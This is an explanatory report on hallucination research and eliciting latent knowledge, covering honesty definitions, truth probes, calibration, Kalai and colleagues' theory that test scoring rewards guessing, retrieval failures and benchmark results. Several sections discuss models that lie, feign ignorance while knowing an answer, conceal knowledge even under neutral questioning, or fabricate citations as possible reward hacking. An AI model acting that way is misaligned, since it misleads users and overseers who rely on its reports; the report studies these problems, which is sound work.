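# Hallucination research and the problem of eliciting a model's latent knowledge

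## What separates a mistaken answer from a dishonest one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in fluent prose, but some of what they write is false. Two lines of research try to change that. Companies drive most of the work on reducing wrong answers, because wrong answers make their products worse. Their researchers have models look things up, check the output against documents, and train models to decline to answer when unsure. The other line comes from AI safety and concerns questions whose answers no human can check. Its researchers want a model to report what it has worked out internally, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge.

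A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the right one, or it can give the same wrong answer while concealing the right one. Teaching it more facts helps with ignorance, but it is much less clear whether this helps with concealment. Hallucination research and work on eliciting latent knowledge share tools and much of their vocabulary, so it is easy to mistake progress on one problem for progress on the other.

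### How a model produces an answer

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model generates text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones (a step called attention) and then runs every token's vector through a small neural network. From the last token's final vector, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt, and repeats the process.

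The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text. They then fine-tune it, commonly by having people rate its answers and training it to give answers that rate well. Neither stage optimizes directly for truth, though truth often helps with both prediction and ratings.

The numbers inside the vectors are the model's activations, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can read them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations alone. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply the activation vector h by a learned list of weights w, add a constant b, and check whether w · h + b is positive. If the vectors had two numbers each instead of thousands, every statement would be a dot on a sheet of paper. If the dots for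 true statements were mostly on one side and those for false statements on the other, training would find the line between them, and the result would be a truth probe. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. But a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which might be truth or something that happens to go along with truth in those examples, such as being easy to verify online.

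### Hallucination, accuracy and grounding

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. In its example, researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three invented answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

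Some researchers reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes a definition that excludes wrong answers with a suitable hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". The broader sense, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, is close enough to both for most purposes. But a reported drop in hallucinations may mean that a model makes fewer errors, or that it hedges more of them.

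The word also has an older sense, which causes more trouble. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to mean output that is false about the world. These senses conflict in one of the paper's examples, where a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher could call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher who tests general knowledge could call it correct.

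Factual accuracy, the share of a model's answers that match the facts, is best kept separate from grounding, which means tying an answer to a supplied source. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a document and an instruction to use only that document. The model must do so even where the document conflicts with its outside knowledge, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. A model that accurately repeats a false document therefore passes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a wider suite of tests, accordingly scores grounding separately from answers that a model gives from memory.

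### One question, six cases

Neither measure assesses honesty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their rare wrong calls, he makes an honest mistake. A second referee wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. His mistake is also honest, but it comes from his false belief about the linesmen rather than from the information they gave him.

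*Truthful AI* (2021) writes the same relations as implications, where S is any statement:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.

A system that is honest and has accurate beliefs is truthful. A system can also be truthful without being honest, because it can state truths it does not believe. A lie, in the ordinary sense, is a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief, and many philosophers add that the speaker must intend to mislead. A liar whose beliefs are mistaken can therefore tell the truth by accident.

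Suppose someone asks what year the fictional Port Ansel lighthouse entered service. The right answer is 1871, but a tourist leaflet misprints it as 1817.

| What happens | Answer | Accurate? | Grounded? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the year and gives it | 1871 | Yes | No source supplied | Yes |
| It does not know and guesses wrong | 1817 | No | No source supplied | Yes, if this is its best guess |
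| It does not know and guesses right | 1871 | Yes | No source supplied | Yes, if this is its best guess |
| It knows and gives a false year | 1817 | No | No source supplied | No: this is a lie |
| It knows and claims ignorance | "I don't know" | No answer to check | No source supplied | No |
| It repeats the leaflet faithfully | 1817 | No | Yes | Depends on what it believes and how it puts it |

Someone marking these answers against a reference book sees only three different outputs. They would mark "1817" wrong whether it came from ignorance, a lie or a bad leaflet, and "1871" right whether the model knew or was lucky. Adding more questions would only measure the model's accuracy more precisely. To tell the rows apart, the marker needs an estimate of what the model believed, and that estimate has to come from something other than the answer being marked.

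For guesses, the table's honesty entries follow Friedl and colleagues, who count an answer as honest if no other value is more probable given the model's own picture of the world. If the model gives 1817 a probability of 12% and every other year less, "1817" is an honest answer to "what is your best guess?", though it would be an odd answer to "do you know?". Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, also require an honest model to recognise what it does not know, so they count a wild guess in a confident tone as dishonest. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) counts only explicit claims that conflict with the model's own judgment as dishonest, which leaves out omissions and differences in confidence. The narrower usage seems better here because, if overconfidence counts as dishonesty, a model can become "more honest" merely by learning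 more facts.

"I don't know" is a statement about the speaker, which *Truthful AI* calls a self-regarding statement, and it is false when the model does know the answer. The reply looks harmless, exactly like the modest one developers want from a model that really is ignorant, and a scoring scheme that rewards caution could even give credit for it.

A model that has no other information and trusts the leaflet's date of 1817 makes an honest mistake. A model that believes the year was 1871 but writes "according to the leaflet, 1817" is also honest, because it asserts only what the leaflet contains. If that model instead states 1817 as the year without citing the leaflet, it contradicts its own belief, even if it is following its instructions.

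### What counts as a model's belief

The last column depends on describing models as knowing things, which some researchers would rather not do. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's objection that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. They think this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans still ended up tracking the truth about a fair number of things. That reply seems right, but it shows only that a text predictor could have beliefs, not that any does.

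*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that almost all the theories of belief it considers would allow language agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to do, to have beliefs. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act, and perhaps to think, in suitable ways. *Are language models rational?* (2024) cautions that a mind can represent something without believing it, as it does in imagination, and that only belief is defective when it is false. So a pattern in a model's activations that correlates with truth is not by itself a belief.

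Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether a pattern inside a model represents a belief, and a pattern can meet each one to varying degrees. It should be accurate on matters where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that it treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites and stays the same when a statement is rephrased. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works for statements about cities and statements about numbers. And the model should use it in producing its output.

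In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested behaviour rather than activations. They gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about every case in three settings, which were screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. From some of the replies they inferred one number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining replies. These predictions put the replies in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and were a good deal less accurate for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is what belief fundamentally is. Their result is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful term for strong models on yes-or-no unknowns, but it is not evidence about models with a reason to mislead.

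As a working definition, a model believes what it consistently asserts when nothing in the context gives it a reason to say otherwise. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition, sampling five replies from the default assistant. It is less clear whose belief should count when the model is playing a role. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of lying under pressure, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also ask the model neutrally several times, and they record "no belief" when its replies disagree.

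In the lighthouse example, the test is to ask for the year in five fresh conversations, without the leaflet or any pressure. A model that lied about the year or feigned ignorance should answer 1871 each time. A model that was guessing will probably give different years, such as 1817, 1854 and 1880. If the model answers 1817 all five times, it is sincerely mistaken.

The definition's weak point is a model that hides what it knows even in the neutral conversation, because its cover story then counts as its belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* addresses questions about things hidden from the person asking, where this problem matters most. For example, a drone might stream its laser scans to an operator who cannot interpret them, while the drone's software can tell from the same data how far away a wall is. Latent knowledge is information of this kind, which a model represents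 or uses internally but may not report. Eliciting it may require examining the model's activations, which is not always possible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true, honesty is "operationally undefined".

### Scoring confidence

Belief also comes in degrees, and much of the research in both areas uses a confidence signal, which is a score that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Either the model states the score or researchers extract it from the model. Such a score can be good in two different ways.

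A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. It discriminates if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Yona and colleagues show that a score can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating: if a model is right 60% of the time and every answer gets a score of 0.6, the scores are calibrated but useless for finding the errors.

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If the positives are six right answers and the negatives are four wrong ones, there are 6 × 4 = 24 positive-negative pairs. The flat score gives all ten answers the same value, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

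Now suppose the score is 0.8 on five of the answers, four of them right, and 0.4 on the other five, two of them right. This is perfectly calibrated too, but the right answer now scores higher in 12 of the 24 pairs, ties in 10, and scores lower in 2. The AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. A user who threw away everything below 0.5 would cut the error rate from 40% to 20% but lose two of the six right answers.

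A score can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be a poor estimate of probability. If every right answer scores 0.3 and every wrong one 0.1, the AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but anyone who read the scores as probabilities would badly underestimate how often the model is right. Rescaling easily fixes this, but it can't fix the constant score of 0.6, which is the same for right and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

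## Why do language models make things up?

A model that never learned when the Port Ansel lighthouse entered service could reply "I don't know", but models often give a year anyway. The most developed explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues, who posted a preprint in September 2025 and published the final version in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining makes a model tend to fill gaps with plausible inventions, even if every document it learned from was true. Developers then judge models on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, so later training doesn't fully remove the tendency.

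### Errors from error-free text

Their proof compares writing text with marking it. Suppose an exam lists many statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half plausible falsehoods picked at random, and the task is to label each one valid or invalid. A language model can sit this exam without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every piece of text. The rule is that it labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which marks badly also writes badly:

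err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv ("iiv" is short for "is it valid") is the share of exam statements it labels wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid texts. δ is the difference between how often the model would write a text above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the text it is learning to imitate.

The factor of two comes from how the exam mixes its statements. Each falsehood that the model labels valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam but more than 1/|E| of what the model writes, so it counts at least twice as much toward the model's writing errors as toward its exam errors. For true statements that the model labels invalid, the argument takes one more step. The model gives each of them very little probability. But if δ is small, it writes low-probability texts about as often as they occur in real text. Little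 of that probability goes to the true ones, so most of it must go to falsehoods.

For example, suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It therefore misclassifies all the true dates and none of the false ones, which makes err_iiv one half. Leaving "I don't know" aside, the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

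The inequality holds for any model whose training data contain no falsehoods, but it is informative only when both subtracted terms are small. The first is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates. The second, δ, measures miscalibration in a weak sense, based on the probabilities of texts rather than confidence in answers. Pretraining should keep δ small because it optimizes prediction, and a model that gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability would predict better if those probabilities were rescaled.

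The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors because it answers "I don't know" to everything. Such a model puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in real text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero or below. This is why OpenAI, summarising the work, could say that hallucinations are not inevitable. They result from imitating text well, and a model can avoid them by imitating it less well. Errors in the training data should make hallucinations more common.

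### Facts that appear once

Large models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes because both follow patterns, but no pattern gives a person's birthday. For facts like this, which have one right answer that can't be inferred from other facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals all appear many times, so the theorem sets no minimum for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

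The argument concerns facts the model never saw, not facts it saw once and forgot. Alan Turing estimated how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear exactly once. Suppose a training set contains ten birthday statements: six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie, and one each about two unknown people. Two of the ten are one-offs, so Turing's estimate is a 20% chance that the next birthday statement is about someone outside the sample. For that person, the model can only guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random only on the rest. Its error rate is very close to the share of one-offs, so the bound can hardly be tightened.

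The full version of the theorem has correction terms. With N training examples and at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the one-off share and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with sr = 20% and δ = 0, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and a hundred million guarantee about 18%. So the simple rule needs a very large training set, which pretraining usually supplies.

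Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation in a controlled setting. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before, on 10,000 samples of facts about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, hallucinations rose from about 0 to about 50%. The simple rule suggests twice that rate, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it. They also deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucinations by up to 40% without hurting accuracy, which fits the theory and challenges developers' routine practice of removing duplicates. The results are good evidence for the mechanism in small, controlled settings. The test was not quite independent, though, since the journal lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute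 of Technology", which match two of the researchers who proposed the theory.

Invented references don't fit the one-off rule well. Models are notorious for making up citations, even though most publications are mentioned several times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a second source of error, a model that represents the material poorly. Their clearest example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word from the previous two. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of" to choose the next word. It therefore can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" and must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models have similar trouble counting letters because they process tokens rather than individual letters. This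 second source of error broadens the theory, but it also means the one-off share alone won't predict how often a model hallucinates on a given topic.

### Why guessing wins on a test

After pretraining, developers could in principle fine-tune a model to abstain wherever it would otherwise invent something, and they have had some success. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with some hallucinations earns 5 or 6.

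An accuracy score can leave out a lot, as results from two OpenAI models show. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first giving only the question and then adding an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
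| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. It also seems to abstain mostly on questions it would get wrong. When it could abstain, it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of all questions, but its accuracy rose by only 6 points, so it was probably right on only about one in ten of the questions it had skipped.

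The classic remedy is to penalise errors. Say a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that is right with probability q can expect q − L(1 − q) from answering. This is above zero when q(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if q is greater than

t = L/(1 + L).

Suppose a model thinks its date for the lighthouse is 60% likely to be right:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score from answering | Best choice |
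|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Giving t points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentives and may be easier for people to follow. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

### The open-rubric experiment

No single penalty suits every question, because a wrong figure for a lift's maximum load could do much more harm than a wrong guess about an acronym. A model also can't adjust to a penalty that appears only in the marking scheme. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, questions that include their own scoring rules.

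To see what difference this makes, they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison between scoring schemes is still useful. They also tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each pair of scores in the table below gives the score for the model alone, then the score with this consistency check. A score of 1 would mean every answer was right.

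| Model | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns score the same answers in two ways, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. With the check, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%, while its accuracy fell by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check, even though it raises the score when each error loses a point.

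With the rubric stated, the check improved every score, including plain accuracy. Abstaining cannot raise accuracy, and with no penalty there is no reason to do it, so for the accuracy scores in the third column the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. At L = 1, the penalty was enough to favour the check whether or not the model was told about it. Stating the rubric also lets the model adjust. Without the check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 once it was told that errors cost a point.

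The models didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, it means that more than a tenth were wrong.

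### What makes a model answer

Other researchers have looked inside models for what determines whether they answer or abstain. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features. Some of these features indicate whether the model recognises the name of, say, an athlete or a film as something it can recall facts about.

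By adding or subtracting these known-entity features, Ferrando and colleagues could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown ones it would normally have declined to discuss. They had found the features in the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training put an existing recognition mechanism to a new use. On this account, a model can hallucinate when a name seems familiar but it has no facts about it.

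In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters choose between answering and abstaining. Just before a model wrote its first word, they took its score for the most likely word to begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely word to begin something like "I don't know". The sign of this margin matched whether the model answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Yet on average 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin. In those cases the model tended to answer even though its activations carried some information indicating that it shouldn't answer.

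To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to every attention head and every small neural network in each model. They trained the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, once while pushing all of them towards on and once while pushing all of them towards off. The parts whose dials resisted the push make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit, typically about 5% of the total. The parts that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which often fail to reverse the earlier parts' effect. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold nearly eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining parts even a thousandfold left many unsupported answers.

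However, the parts that favour answering do more than compete with those that favour abstaining. They also carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so removing them made models answer more often rather than less. This information is useful in practice. A small classifier trained on the circuit's activity made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, and cut mistaken abstentions from 32% to 13%. This report returns later to how far such signals can be trusted in general.

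This evidence makes it harder to blame every hallucination on ignorance, since a model can have a usable internal warning signal and answer anyway. It does little to explain why training produces models that do this. Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their circuit may not explain why a model gives the wrong year for a real lighthouse.

### Is the incentive really to blame?

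Some critics think hallucination has a more basic cause than scoring. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Gary Marcus argues that language models imitate what people say and never check facts. His argument is close to the pretraining half of the theory, and the features that track familiarity don't refute it, because recognising a name isn't the same as checking a claim. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini declines most SimpleQA questions while o4-mini answers nearly all of them. Both began by imitating text, so something in their later development must account for the difference.

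Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. One of their proofs lists every possible model and every possible question, then defines the "truth" so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second on the second, and so on. Another uses the halting problem, which is that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Both proofs seem sound as limits on what a model can answer correctly, but they don't show that a model must state falsehoods, because the first counts "I don't know" as a failure and the second allows only yes or no. They also don't show how often a model will be wrong about ordinary questions. Mohsin and colleagues disagree with OpenAI mostly over whether abstaining counts as failing, and they also list benchmarks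 that reward confident fabrication among the causes of hallucination.

A more serious gap is that the incentive account rests mainly on an argument about what scoring rewards, and nobody has shown how much of today's hallucination the scoring causes. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate fabrication caused by incentives from fabrication caused by inability. He registered his predictions in advance, then put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models, from base models to fully trained chatbots. Some questions concerned well-known works, some concerned real but obscure ones, and some had no correct citation. He reasoned that if training rewards answers that merely look well sourced, fabrication should rise most for the obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate is greatest.

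The estimated share of responses about obscure works that contained a fabricated citation rose from about 5% in base models to 57% after full training. The share also rose for well-known works, and the difference between the two rises was not statistically significant. Asking for citations raised the rate from 34% to 74% in trained models but lowered it from 9% to 1% in base models. Base models seldom cite anything, so their low rates are not evidence of caution.

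Naboulsi also built a crude grader that looked only at surface features of citations. It favored the trained models' output 86% of the time, largely because they cited more, so training with a reward like this could encourage fabrication. But trained models are also better at following instructions, and a model that complies with a request for sources when it has none will invent them. He concludes that reward hacking, meaning a high score on a stand-in for the real goal, is possible but unproven. Testing this would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes too.

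Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA. The incentive probably does push models toward making things up, but how strongly is unknown. Better scoring would still help developers choose more cautious models. But as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, open rubrics, which tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer, don't test whether it can judge for itself how much an error matters. People rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. Someone who asks how many people a lift can hold expects the model to work out that a wrong answer could be dangerous.

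## How far do retrieval, grounding and abstention reduce false answers?

A model that lacks a fact can retrieve it or decline to answer instead of inventing one, and developers have worked hard on both approaches. Retrieval helps most when somebody has published the right answer, but the reply then also depends on what the search finds and how the model uses it.

### How a model looks something up

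Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search when the Port Ansel lighthouse entered service. A typical retrieval system goes through five steps.

1. **Search.** The model turns the question into a query, such as "Port Ansel lighthouse opening year". A search engine scores documents against the query, either by the words they share or by comparing vectors that represent their meanings.
2. **Select.** The system keeps a handful of the best-scoring passages, since a prompt has limited room.
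3. **Insert.** It pastes those passages into the prompt next to the question, each with a label.
4. **Generate.** The model writes its reply. If a passage contains "1871", that year becomes a much more likely continuation, but nothing forces the model to use it.
5. **Cite.** The model adds the label of a passage to the claim it is supposed to support.

The search can go wrong before it returns anything. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model needs some knowledge to search efficiently, because it has to understand the context and any acronyms in the question. The correct answer may not be online, or a page with an error may rank first. The selected passage may cover a related subject without answering the question, which leaves the model to fill the gap from memory. The model may also ignore a good passage because it remembers a different answer.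 And because it generates citations like any other text, it can cite a real page for a claim that the page doesn't contain.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) set up several of these failures, with ten questions for each. It tested three old OpenAI models, so the kinds of failure matter more than the rates. GPT-4o-mini answered all ten questions for which two supplied sources contradicted each other, when it should have abstained. It also answered three of the ten questions for which the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped both failures, but the model then also refused one of the ten questions it could have answered.

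Hintsanen also built an automatic gate that blocks weakly supported answers. It computes

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

where A is the share of three sampled answers that agree, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. With contradictory sources, it still let through seven answers out of ten. The model had picked one source and kept to it, so A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even at those minimums, S is only about 0.54. Checks of this kind can catch a model that is improvising, but a model that steadily repeats the leaflet will pass them.

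### Faithful to the source, or true?

In a second test, Hintsanen gave the same models 100 general-knowledge questions with no documents and counted every answer as a hallucination. By default, the models answered all 100, so their hallucination rate was 100%, although some of their answers may well have been correct. That scoring makes sense for a system that must rely only on supplied evidence, but it doesn't measure how often the models were wrong.

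The same distinction separates two current tests from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, both described in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 gives AI agents 120 legal tasks from 24 areas of practice. Graders check the work against each task's source documents and give no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. Like the FACTS Grounding test, it should pass a memo that copies a wrong date from the case file. AA-Omniscience supplies no documents and compares each answer with a reference answer from an authoritative source, so the same wrong date would fail.

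A law firm can correct its own files but can't easily spot a clause that a model made up, so it has good reason to want the first kind of test.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

AA-Omniscience tests models' knowledge without letting them look anything up. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The prompt tells the model to answer only if confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong.

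A second model then grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four classes, and N is their total, then

- accuracy = c/N
- hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)
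- index = 100 × (c − i)/N.

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score, runs from −100 to 100. It subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator includes only the questions the model failed to get right. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or about 37% of all questions, even though it had been told to abstain when unsure.

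The hallucination rate can also rise while a model makes fewer errors. If a model goes from 40 right and 30 wrong answers per hundred questions to 70 right and 18 wrong, the rate rises from 50% to 60%.

A low rate can be just as misleading, because a model can achieve one by hardly ever answering. Before the October update to the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that abstained from every question would score 0 on the index, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested.

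### Where accuracy stands in late 2026

In November 2025 the best index score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By late October 2026 the best score was 54, achieved by Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google was then releasing only to selected users. Most of the figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the firm's results page. The figures marked "about" and the column of wrong answers are calculated from the others using the formulas above.

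| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 70% | 22% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets 20 more questions per hundred right than Gemini 4 Argon, and about 20 more wrong. These differences cancel out in the Net Score. Someone brainstorming might prefer Fable, but someone looking up a drug dose would be better off with Argon.

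Not all newer models are more cautious. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Its hallucination rate was 59%, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier.

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from many leading companies and kept the set hard enough to challenge them, so a chatbot should do better on ordinary questions. Because the test allows no tools, the scores also can't show how many of the remaining errors a web search would fix.

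### The same question on another day

Public chatbots also have to keep up with facts that change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The first results cover 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria, including consistency, which meant that a chatbot gave materially the same answer on different days and however the question was worded.

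Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave the rule for one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

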